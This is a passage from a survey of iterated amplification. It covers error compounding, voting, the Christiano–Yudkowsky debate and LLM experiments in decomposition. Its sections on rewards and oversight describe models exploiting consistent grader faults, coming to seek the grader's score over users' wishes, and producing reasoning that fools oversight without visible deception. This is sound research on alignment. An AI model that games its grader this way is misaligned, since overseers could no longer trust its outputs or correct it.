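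People are still useful here, because someone following a manual can understand a question with a typing error in it, and the manual can include many sanity checks. But they can only notice and correct problems that show up in the few words they see. Longer questions would leave more room for common sense, but also more room for manipulation.

Others compare HCH to a huge bureaucracy. Some of the usual problems with bureaucracies shouldn't arise, since copies of one person have no rival careers to protect. But even people who trust each other may find it hard to tell which part of a project caused a failure, or how much a week's delay in one team sets back another. Companies can use prices to communicate some of this information, while HCH would have to work it out through questions and answers.

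Defenders of HCH reply that this makes it inefficient rather than incapable. HCH is an ideal with no limit on its size, so it could devote more than 99% of its effort to checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticizing one another. This is a fair defence of the ideal, and real organisations do achieve things that no individual could. The defence is weaker for mistakes that every copy of the same person would make, because the copies doing the checking have the same blind spots. It is also weaker for a real system, because all that checking uses resources during training.

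More thinking also can't make up for missing evidence. Small errors in weather measurements grow over time, so even an enormous tree couldn't forecast the exact weather months ahead from today's measurements. Collecting new data would often take much less work than reasoning further from the old. An overseer can ask for new data, but only if the system has some way to get it.

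## Do errors or unwanted aims build up over the rounds?

HCH is an ideal in which every person in the tree does their part. A trained X makes mistakes, and each round builds on answers from the round before. Suppose H asks X b subquestions, each answer is wrong with probability e, the mistakes are independent, and a single mistake spoils the combined answer. The combined answer is then wrong with probability

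1 − (1 − e)^b

For e = 1% and ten subquestions, the error rate is 9.6%. If X learns to reproduce these labels exactly, including the mistakes, the error rate rises to 63% in the next round, and almost all the labels are wrong in the round after that. A lower starting error rate only delays this, and even one in a million grows to 63% after six rounds.

The formula is pessimistic, because many combined answers are still good when one subanswer is bad. For example, an overseer who takes the middle value of five ridership forecasts loses little accuracy if one of them is absurd. The formula also leaves out anything that might correct the labels between rounds. In the 2018 experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one band of powers to the next, probably in part because H combined just two of X's answers at a time.

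### Reliability amplification

The usual way to make an unreliable calculation reliable is to repeat it. If H asks each subquestion three times and takes the majority answer, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three answers are, which has probability

3e² − 2e³

For e = 1%, this is about 0.03%. Combining ten such answers gives a failure rate of 0.3%, so the next round starts below the 1% that X started with.

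| | One answer each, starting at 1% | Majority of three, starting at 1% | Majority of three, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 7% |
| After round 2 | 63% | 0.03% | 13% |
| After round 3 | Over 99.9% | 0.0002% | 39% |

With ten subquestions, voting wins only if X starts below about 3.5%. Above that, three answers slow the build-up but don't stop it.

In October 2016, Christiano proposed a more general version of this, called reliability amplification. It addresses a worse failure than a wrong sum, in which an agent X behaves well nearly all the time but has some small probability of acting like an adversary. Three copies of X discuss what to do, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the combined system picks at random among those with the most votes.

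Nothing helps if two of the three copies are adversaries, but the probability of that is only about 3e². The scheme therefore depends on what happens when one copy is bad and two are good. If the good copies recognise each other's proposals somewhat more often than chance, the failure rate falls a little, and repeating the process can reduce it further.

Good copies will agree on an arithmetic problem because it has one right answer, but they may produce three good transit plans that have nothing in common. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies can't come to an agreement, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. A series of actions is harder still, because each copy may have a different plan in mind, and only the copy whose first step wins knows what was supposed to come next. If that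 copy later fails, the other two can take over only if all three have worked out a shared plan. The copies also need roughly equal ability, because a much cleverer adversary could persuade the other two.

Voting has a price too, since copies that spend their time criticising one another have less time for the question. Suppose a round of splitting adds Δ′ to X's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of voting costs Δ in capability and divides the failure rate by R. Christiano's condition for coming out ahead on both is

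Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

If splitting multiplies failures by 10 and voting divides them by 100, one round of voting offsets the failures added by two rounds of splitting. For capability to grow overall, that round of voting must reduce capability by less than the two rounds of splitting add. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that this would hold, and wrote that cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach if reliability amplification didn't work well.

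### When the copies share a mistake

This arithmetic holds only if the copies fail independently. But they are copies of one network, so when one gets a question wrong, the others often will too. If X gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three copies gets it wrong 65% of the time. Voting also helps much less when the copies share even some of their failures. Suppose X fails 1% of the time and all the copies share half of those failures. Voting removes nearly all of the other half, but over ten subquestions the chance of a failure is still about 5%.

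*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same problem for AI agents that do safety research. Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make mistakes that are more closely related than those of human researchers. Some of these mistakes may also look unlike human ones, so a reviewer can miss a fault that would be easy to correct. Three matching answers from X are therefore only weak evidence to an overseer that the answer is right.

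*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most impressive demonstration of voting so far, and the researchers took care to address shared mistakes. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A language model that gets 99% of moves right would typically fail after about 100 moves.

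Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh call of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

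They also threw away any answer that was very long or badly formatted, because the model had often become confused while writing it. Answers of more than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the long answers had little effect on the average error rate, but discarding badly formatted ones reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

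No outside check removed errors during the run, but the researchers knew the right answer to every step in advance, which they used to measure error rates and choose the model and the size of the lead required in the vote. They also supplied the strategy, and no model trained on the results. So the experiment shows that voting can protect a very long chain of tiny steps from errors when somebody has already split the task correctly and the mistakes are mostly independent.

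### What happens when models train on the labels

Training might make mistakes worse by copying them, but it can also average them out. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn planned to measure the effect on errors using the code from the 2018 experiments. He would make the overseer fail on purpose, see how the overall failure rate changed, and repeat the test with reinforcement learning in place of imitation. Möhn left AI alignment research in 2020, and the results released by then cover only imitation, with a tiny model and easy tasks.

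Encouragingly, X became more reliable than the faulty amplified system it was learning from, without an outside check to remove the bad labels. Suppose H labels s^7(1) correctly 90% of the time and otherwise gives a random number. The right answer is still by far the most common label, so a model that always gives the most common label is always right. Training can correct random errors in this way, but not a mistake that H makes every time. Möhn warned that the experiments yielded few insights, and that mistakes in running them had made some of the other results useless.

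The small transformers that Lee and colleagues trained on their own answers to slightly harder problems provide much better data. For multiplication, the networks started with correct products of numbers with up to five digits. Without filtering the labels, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit products was only 13.7% after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks got 31% of five-digit by six-digit products right, but when at least four of them agreed on an answer, it was right 93.3% of the time. By also discarding suspiciously short answers, the researchers got nearly perfect accuracy up to nine digits by nine. Voting helps because separately trained networks make partly different mistakes, which may not be true of copies of one X.

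Lee and colleagues also deliberately put mistakes into the labels after 5 or 20 rounds of training on addition, then trained for five more rounds. The networks tolerated wrong labels up to a certain proportion, beyond which their accuracy on the next level of difficulty collapsed. That proportion was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Random numbers did less damage than missing digits or digits that were off by one, which are the mistakes these networks make naturally. This fits the explanation of Möhn's result, since random mistakes average out and regular ones look like a pattern to learn. The networks did not correct themselves, and their accuracy on the questions they had labelled wrongly fell further as training went on.

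Most of these experiments had no outside check, though the networks also kept training on the original correct examples. For mazes, Lee and colleagues also tried a program that tested whether each move was possible and whether the path ended in the right place. This worked about as well as keeping only the answers on which three networks agreed. Checking the moves helped considerably more than checking the end point, which is encouraging for a method that builds answers out of small steps, at least where somebody can check the steps.

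A collapse reported in September 2026 came from a loop that looks more like amplification. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, worked with language-model agents that carry out tasks in text-based environments. The teacher is a model that has a summary of a finished attempt to help it. The student starts as the same model without the summary, and trains to act as the teacher would. In the next cycle, the student becomes the teacher. Here are the success rates of the larger of two models on unfamiliar household tasks:

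| | Before training | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing method | 57.0% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| The same method with the remedy | 57.0% | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

The existing method improved the agent at first but eventually left it worse than before training. This seems to be partly because learning to act without the summary also changed how the model used a summary, which made each student a worse teacher. The remedy focuses training on the steps where the summary makes the most difference, and penalises the student for using summaries differently from its teacher. It doesn't rely on an outside check to remove bad labels, but the agents collected fresh experience from the environment in every cycle, and there were only three cycles.

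Iterated amplification could have the same trouble if learning to answer hard questions made X worse at the subquestions. In 2018, D included the subquestions throughout training, which protected against this.

### Does each round preserve the model's aims?

A model can be wrong about ridership while still trying to give the overseer an honest forecast. Here, a model is *aligned* if it is trying to do what its overseer wants, whether or not it succeeds. Christiano's case for iterated amplification is an argument by induction that every round leaves the model aligned:

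1. The first model is weak and aligned.
2. An aligned overseer working with copies of an aligned model is also aligned, and more capable than the model alone.
3. The amplified system is more capable than the model it trains, so it can oversee the training well enough to keep the new model aligned.

If the second and third steps hold in every round, the last model is aligned, however capable it has become. Nobody has to align a very powerful system from scratch, because there is always a trusted system only slightly less capable than the one being trained.

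Small gaps can still add up to a large risk. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models chains of overseers and calculates how many levels give the best chance of success. In its numerical examples, even the best chance is below 52% when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. A chess player with that lead would win about ten games in eleven. The chance of success falls further for stronger systems. The calculations cover oversight in general, and the figures could be quite different for iterated amplification.

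In March 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long criticism of the argument, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the second step, arguing that good parts don't necessarily make a good whole. Suppose thousands of kind people each work for one day, passing notes according to rules, and together carry out a computation that none of them understands. Their kindness has no effect on what the computation does, because none of them can see that it is doing harm.

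Yudkowsky's test case was a tree of people who each know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day. He asked whether they could invent an optimisation method that depends on advanced calculus. If they could do it only by blindly following rules that amount to a smarter mind, then that mind's aims would matter rather than the people's.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts can add up to a system that pursues something else, but argued that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever earns approval. The plan was to start with agents that don't do this kind of optimisation and combine them in ways that add capability without introducing it. Whether this is possible depends on how far people can split up difficult thinking, and Christiano hoped that experiments on concrete tasks would settle this. Ought's experiments later tested whether groups could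 get the right answers, but they were far too small to show whether a large tree would keep to its members' aims.

The other main objection was about distillation. Yudkowsky liked the idea of copying people exactly, because an exact copy of a decent person is also decent. Testing a system's results gives no such guarantee. For example, a program that solves Rubik's Cubes might also use the computer's memory chips to send out radio signals, and checking the solved cubes wouldn't reveal this. But copying a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system able to imitate people closely enough might therefore have to be dangerously capable already, before the method had made anything safe.

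Christiano accepted that perfect imitation wasn't realistic but said the plan didn't depend on it. A poor copy could "mess up all over the place" and still be safe, provided it wasn't working toward some goal of its own. To make sure of that, the overseer would need ways to understand why the model acts as it does and to find the situations in which it would behave worst. Christiano considered both problems hard and unsolved, and said that a proof that either was impossible to solve would be nearly enough reason to abandon the approach.

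Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed training a great many predictors and consulting a real person wherever the predictors disagreed, an earlier idea for getting honest imitation out of untrustworthy systems. Yudkowsky took this to mean a million predictors. Christiano had by then become pessimistic about the idea, and agreed that even a tenfold slowdown would make competing with other developers nearly hopeless.

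Language models have since weakened one of these objections by learning to imitate much human writing well before anyone built the superintelligence that Yudkowsky feared would have to come first. Their imitation is far from exact, though, so his question about how quickly good aims fade as the copies get worse is still open.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment. The researchers gave language models an unusual trait, such as flattery, superstition or contempt for people, then repeatedly trained models on the output of their predecessors. Another model scored the strength of the trait out of 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

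When the models learned by imitation, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. In the experiments with documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, and small changes in the setup could prevent it. One model became steadily more superstitious when it started from 24 examples, but with 26 the trait nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. When a trait did grow, the writing usually became incoherent, in one case turning into rows of lucky emojis.

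Training on preferences gave a different result. In these runs, the model learned to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model. Traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the latest version, but mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. No outside check removed the traits in any of these experiments.

This is mildly reassuring about imitation, since a slight bias in the first model doesn't seem to grow by itself. But a trait that persists without growing is still a problem if the model becomes more capable every round. This loop didn't test that case, because nothing in it made the models more capable. It also differs from the 2018 algorithm, in which X continues from its latest version instead of starting again.

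### Copying answers or earning a reward

An overseer's random failures do more harm when a model imitates its answers than when the model learns from its scores. Suppose the amplified system fails at random 1% of the time. A model that copies its answers in the proportions it sees will also fail 1% of the time, and the next round will multiply that failure rate. If the amplified system instead scores the model's answers between 0 and 1, the same failures change the average score of any answer by at most 0.01. A harmful answer still scores much lower on average than a good one, so the model learns to avoid it. Christiano saw this as a form of reliability amplification built into reinforcement learning.

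A model trained on the overseer's scores can learn to exploit a fault that occurs every time. Suppose the overseer always gives full marks to a transit plan that cites a certain kind of study, however bad the plan is. A model that copies the overseer's own plans will cite such studies about as often as the overseer does. But a model that learns from scores can get full marks by citing them in every plan, and it will probably learn to do so if it tries enough variations.

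The model may also come to aim at the score itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. A model's motive is hard to infer from behaviour alone. If a model learns that its grader favours a certain style of code and starts using it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like that style too.

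To separate the two, the researchers trained each version on made-up documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. So reinforcement learning can move a model toward pleasing its grader, at least when nothing in training works against it. The experiment didn't involve an amplified overseer, but approval-based amplification also trains the model on a grader's scores.

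### What the overseer would have to see

An overseer who reads only X's answers can't tell an honest forecast from one written to earn a good score if both look right. In network security, the overseer might see every bit X sends and still not know which ones could cause trouble. The overseer needs to know what X knows about its own output, including why X expects it to work. Christiano calls this informed oversight.

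One suggestion is to train a second model that shares X's parameters and explains X's choices to the overseer. In early rounds, people would also need tools for inspecting the inner workings of simple networks. In later rounds, the amplified version of an earlier model would do most of the inspecting. The transcripts can't replace this inspection because they show only how H made the labels.

An overseer who can see X's reasoning clearly may still miss some problems. The overseer could recognise a plan to deceive the grader, but training by reward reinforces whatever scores well, and that may be an innocent-looking line of thought that happens to trigger a fault in the grader's judgment. X would then have no plan to deceive anyone for the overseer to find. To catch the problem, the overseer would have to notice that the score was undeserved, using the same judgment that gave the score.

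Tests of behaviour can supply some of what is missing. A developer could ask X the same questions after every round and look for drift, as Roe and colleagues did, or teach X that its grader and its users want different things and see which it follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that the second test could also work for other traits that are hard to measure because models can often tell when they are being tested. But such a test can only check for a trait that somebody has already thought of.

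If a test finds a fault, the overseer still has to trace its source. A mistaken idea may have entered through one subquestion several rounds earlier and affected thousands of labels since. Learning that a final answer had turned out badly would give the overseer a place to start looking, but for a transit system that might take years.

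## What has been tried with large language models?

Large language models can answer many subquestions in ordinary language, and often suggest them, so researchers have tried parts of iterated amplification on novels, integrals, proofs and web research. Four questions show how close each attempt comes to the original method:

- Who splits the task?
- Does an outside check show whether the answer is right?
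- Do the developers train the model on the combined answers, so that it can later give them directly?
- Do they repeat the process with the improved model?

For the original proposal, the answers to the four questions are, in order, a person, no, yes and yes. In the 2018 experiments, a program replaced the person. No published attempt with a large language model appears to match the proposal on all four.

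### Summarizing novels

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. Christiano helped manage the team, which describes its method as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task.

People can judge a book summary, but it takes a long time. Reading a book took more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took at least another hour. In the time it took to collect 100,000 human judgments and examples for small pieces of books, people could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books. GPT-3 couldn't read a whole book at once, because it could take in only 2,048 tokens.

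A program did all the splitting:

1. The program cut the book into sections of around 600 tokens, about 200 per book.
2. The model summarized each section, with its summaries of earlier sections as background.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarized the result.
4. They repeated this with the new summaries until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three levels of combining.

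People wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries for reinforcement learning. At the higher levels, they read the model's summaries from the level below instead of the book. This part resembles amplification because a person with the model's help could judge in minutes what would otherwise have taken more than 12 hours.

The test used the 40 most popular books published in 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average they were significantly better than the model's.

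Many of the errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Love or resentment that builds slowly can also be lost, because each hint is too minor to include in a section summary. Ought had run into the same difficulty with film reviews.

The summaries also tended to read like lists of events. A version of GPT-3 trained only by imitation wrote nine summaries of Barack Obama's memoir. The best one introduces a woman named Laura with advanced breast cancer, then moves straight on to policy in the Middle East.

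The results are mixed on whether a training signal for small pieces can be built up into one for the whole task. Extra training on the sections usually led to better summaries one level up, as amplification requires. But training on the first group of sections and their combined summary worked about as well as training on the whole tree, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline or rule out a bug. Noisier human judgments were one likely difficulty. People agreed with each other less when working from less coherent summaries.

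People also judged each combined summary only against the summaries below it. If one of those wrongly mentioned a marriage proposal, a combined summary that repeated the mistake counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred people to use the lower summaries as a guide and check the original text when necessary, but GPT-3's short memory and the extra work for the people judging made this impractical.

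The team never trained a model to summarize a whole book in one step. That would have required a model that could read far more text at once, and would have saved little computation, because summarizing the sections was most of the work. So the project had an overseer's judgment and several rounds of training, but lacked the distillation step that would have replaced the tree.

### Practising on easier integrals

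Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, replaced human judgment with a numerical test. When a model can't solve an integral, it writes easier variants, then easier variants of those, and trains on all of them by reinforcement learning. The model practices on the variants but never uses their solutions as part of its solution to the original integral. Iterated amplification, by contrast, uses the answers to subquestions to produce a label for the original question.

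The test relies on the fact that a correct solution F of the integral of f satisfies

F(b) − F(a) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from a to b

for any interval on which f is well behaved. The checker picks five random points between −10 and 10, computes both sides over a short interval around each, and accepts the solution if they always agree to within 1%. For example, the integral of 1/x² is −1/x, and between 2 and 2.1 both sides are about 0.0238. A program can do this without knowing how to solve the integral. Early models got credit for trivial answers such as the integration symbol itself, so the researchers added filters to reject them.

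The models were not very good at telling which integrals are easier. In an example from the paper, the original is

∫ (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx

and the first "easier" variant is

∫ x²/(x⁴ + 1) dx

The original's denominator is (x² + 1)², so the fraction reduces to 1/(x² + 1) and the answer is arctan x. The variant takes considerably more work. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than the problems they came from, and in one experiment about 8% were effectively unsolvable. The unsolvable variants wasted computation but did little harm, because the model earns no reward on a problem it never solves.

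In that experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using about 5,000 variants they had generated from ten integrals. Its accuracy on 100 other integrals rose from 1% to 82%. The low starting score isn't surprising, because they had deliberately chosen problems beyond the model's ability. When they trained the model on the ten original integrals alone, its accuracy never exceeded 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps.

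Simonds and Yoshiyama attribute the difference to the gradual increase in difficulty. This is plausible because a model that solves nothing gets no reward to learn from. However, the successful run also had about 500 times as many problems, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of easier problems from the benefit of more problems. The trained model still had trouble with integrals that need several techniques at once. Combining solutions to simpler parts might have helped with those.

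A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, took the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a contest with 20 integrals. It had trained on 9,000 variants of problems from earlier years:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% |
| The 7B model before this training | 50% |
| The 7B model after this training | 73% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 80% |
| The 7B model with extra training on each question it got wrong | 90% |

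The last score isn't comparable with the others. The researchers generated about 800 variants of each question that the model had failed, trained the model on them for 100 steps, and counted the question as solved if the model answered it correctly at any point. They used the checker to detect a correct answer, while o1 had no checker. However, the extra training worked better than letting the model try each question 100 times.

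### Proving theorems in pieces

In mathematics, a model can combine the solutions to smaller problems and have a program check the combined solution. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

A proof that n² + n is always even, for instance, could have two subgoals. One is that n² + n equals n(n + 1), and the other is that either n or n + 1 is even. DeepSeek's procedure for harder theorems works like this:

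1. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, plans the proof in ordinary language and writes a Lean outline with a gap for each subgoal.
2. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, tries to prove each subgoal. It can assume the earlier ones.
3. If it proves them all, a program puts the pieces together into a complete proof.
4. The complete proof and DeepSeek-V3's plan become a training example.

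DeepSeek kept only theorems that the small model had failed to prove directly. In each example, therefore, the two models together did something that the small one couldn't do alone, which is what amplification is supposed to achieve. There were only hundreds of these examples, but the subgoals also became training problems, which were easier than the theorems they came from.

DeepSeek improved the small model by expert iteration. In each round, the best version so far attempted the problems still unsolved, and any proof that Lean accepted became training data for the next version. DeepSeek then trained a model with 671 billion parameters on the results, including the combined proofs, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not.

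During this stage, the model's proofs often departed from the planned subgoals. The 2018 method allows a trained model to do this, but DeepSeek found that penalizing proofs that left out planned steps helped early in training, especially for complex theorems. Splitting remained useful to the model after training, at least for writing long proofs.

With 8,192 attempts per theorem, the finished model proved 88.9% of the 244 theorems in the test half of miniF2F, a collection of school and olympiad problems. That was a record in April 2025. With a single attempt per theorem, the model proved 61.9%. It also solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

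A result on the other half of miniF2F gives a better idea of what the splitting contributed. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the outlines, the small prover solved 90.2% of those problems, compared with 91.0% for the finished model. However, the problems were part of the training material, and DeepSeek-V3 is itself a very large model.

Of all the work with language models, this probably comes closest to the full loop, because it splits problems, combines the answers and trains on the result. Lean makes it safe to leave the splitting to a model. If DeepSeek-V3 proposes a false subgoal, the prover can't prove it, so no training example results. A bad split wastes some computation but, unlike in the RSA-2048 example, can't produce a wrong label.

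### Deep Cogito's version of IDA

Deep Cogito, a company in San Francisco, says it trains its language models by iterated distillation and amplification. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (April 2025) announced five models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, that started from open models in the Llama and Qwen families. A small team developed them in about 75 days.

In the amplification step of each round, the model uses more computation to find a better answer, through techniques similar to reasoning at length before answering, checking answers and sampling several responses. In the distillation step, Deep Cogito trains the model to reach the better answer with less computation. The company describes no human overseer who splits questions into easier ones, so its method is more like AlphaGo Zero's. It cites AlphaGo as an example but doesn't say which version.

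AlphaGo Zero could rely on the result of each game, whereas Deep Cogito says it uses its method for all kinds of tasks, not only mathematics and code. For open-ended questions, something has to determine which of several answers is best and whether longer reasoning improved or worsened an answer. In its announcements, the company doesn't explain how it does this or how many rounds it ran.

Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) followed in July with four models of 70 to 671 billion parameters. The company makes these claims about the largest:

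- It matches or exceeds the DeepSeek models available at the time, both with and without written-out reasoning.
- Its reasoning is 60% shorter than that of the latest version of DeepSeek's R1.
- It falls somewhat short of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

Training all eight model sizes cost less than $3.5 million, including data and more than a thousand experiments. The cost was low partly because Deep Cogito started from models that other companies had already paid to pretrain.

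Successful distillation should shorten a model's reasoning, since a model that has absorbed the results of long reasoning needs less of it. But Deep Cogito also gave its largest model a training signal for the reasoning itself, to discourage wandering. That signal could have shortened the reasoning even if amplification had contributed nothing.

The benchmark results have a similar problem. In April, Deep Cogito pointed out that its 70B model outperformed Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had trained with the help of a larger model. But the two models differ in their training data and probably in much else. Deep Cogito hasn't published a controlled comparison, which would start from the same model and use the same data and computation, with and without repeated amplification. So the results show that a small company trained competitive models cheaply, but not how much of this was due to IDA.

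Deep Cogito's results also provide little evidence about alignment. The company calls IDA an alignment strategy that isn't limited by the overseer's intelligence, but the results it reports measure capabilities such as answering questions and using tools. Christiano's argument that each round preserves a model's aims depended on an overseer who remains in charge of the amplified system, and Deep Cogito's version has no clear equivalent. The company called IDA a promising research direction in July 2025 and again described it as one research direction in August 2026.

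### Models that learn to delegate

Other researchers have let the model decide how to split a task while it is in use. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) does this for texts too long or too dense for a model to read in one go. A programming environment holds the text, and the model sees only basic information, such as the text's length and opening. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces, calls a language model on as many pieces as necessary and combines the answers.

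One test asked for all the pairs of entries in a long list that met some condition. GPT-5 could read the whole list but scored only 0.1 out of 100. Here are its scores, and those of the open model Qwen3-Coder, with different amounts of help:

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With the programming environment but no calls | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| With one level of calls | 58.0 | 23.1 |
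| With up to three levels of calls | 76.0 | 21.1 |

With one level of recursion, most of the gain for both GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder came from being able to handle the text with code. Subcalls added a further gain, but more levels of recursion helped only GPT-5. Qwen3-Coder often made programming errors, and its subcalls made the same kind of error when they could write code too. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent rerun with two other models, also found that deeper recursion can backfire. The models made redundant calls, stopped following the required format and used far more time and computation.

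Human advice about how to split problems still made a big difference. On a benchmark of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could write code and make calls, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints about how to break the problems down. In mathematics, it solved 26.0% alone and 32.0% with code, calls and hints. With code and calls but no hints, it solved only 5.6%, evidently because it split the problems badly.

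Most of these experiments involved no training. In one that did, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting up long texts. Its results on four unrelated tasks improved by a median of 28%, and it became more than three times as fast. In another, they used reinforcement learning with checkable answers to train a model with 4 billion parameters on shorter texts, and it learned to handle much longer ones.

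This training aims at nearly the opposite of distillation, because the small model learns to ask subquestions and will still have to ask them next time. The difference matters less for a long text, which the model would have to process piece by piece anyway. Direct answers may now be possible for novels, since GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens, more than most novels contain. This capacity removes the main obstacle to distillation in OpenAI's 2021 project.

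In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can call a copy of itself as part of its own writing. It writes down a subproblem, pauses while a fresh copy works on it, then continues with only the copy's answer added to its text. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares learning to work this way with learning ordinary step-by-step reasoning, in which the model keeps everything it has written in view.

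The Chinese company Moonshot AI has trained a much larger model to delegate. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a main model that divides up a task, creates subagents for the parts and runs them at the same time. The company says the main model can direct up to 100 subagents through as many as 1,500 steps, without anyone defining roles or workflows in advance.

Moonshot trains only the main model and keeps the subagents, which are earlier versions of it, fixed during this training. If they all learned at once, Moonshot couldn't tell from a wrong final answer whether the main model had split the task badly or a subagent had made a mistake, and some errors might go unnoticed even when the final answer was correct. With fixed subagents, any improvement has to come from better delegation.

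The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (use of subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Without the first part, the main model tended to end up doing everything itself. But rewarding it for using subagents could lead it to create many unnecessary ones, so the second part rewards subtasks that subagents finish. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result.

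Moonshot also limits how long a task may take, counting only the slowest subagent at each stage. Suppose the main model takes one step to hand out three subtasks, which need 5, 6 and 20 steps. The stage then counts as 21 steps, one for the main model and 20 for the longest subtask. Splitting the longest subtask into two of 10 steps would reduce the count to 11, but splitting one of the shorter ones would not change it. The limit therefore encourages the main model to split tasks in ways that save time, rather than just to create more subtasks.

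In broad web searches, delegation raised the model's score for finding the right items from 72.8% to 79.0% and made it up to 4.5 times as fast. Both comparisons are with a single agent, so they measure the benefit of the whole arrangement. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct parallel agents, found that Kimi K2.5 ran more agents at once than most other models. But the time saved depended on how well the models organized the work, not on how many agents they ran at once.

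Kimi K2.5 is good evidence that a model can learn to split tasks when it is trained on an outside score for the whole task. It isn't evidence that overseers can be made steadily more capable, each building on the last, because Moonshot doesn't train the subagents on the combined results, and they are no better at their subtasks at the end of training than at the beginning unless the developers swap in a larger model.

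### Smaller pieces of the loop

Researchers have also tested some parts of the method separately. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learns to write subquestions and earns a reward when they help a second model reach the right answer. The subquestions then guide the training of a third model. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, the project behind the 2025 plan by Mai and colleagues, would use a similar reward but keep each subtask within the ability of a weaker model, so that people could judge it.

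Repeated training can have a large effect even without splitting tasks into parts. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained each model on outputs that users had selected from the previous model, and later models found much longer plans. The selection acted as a reward that nobody had explicitly defined, which the researchers consider a safety concern.

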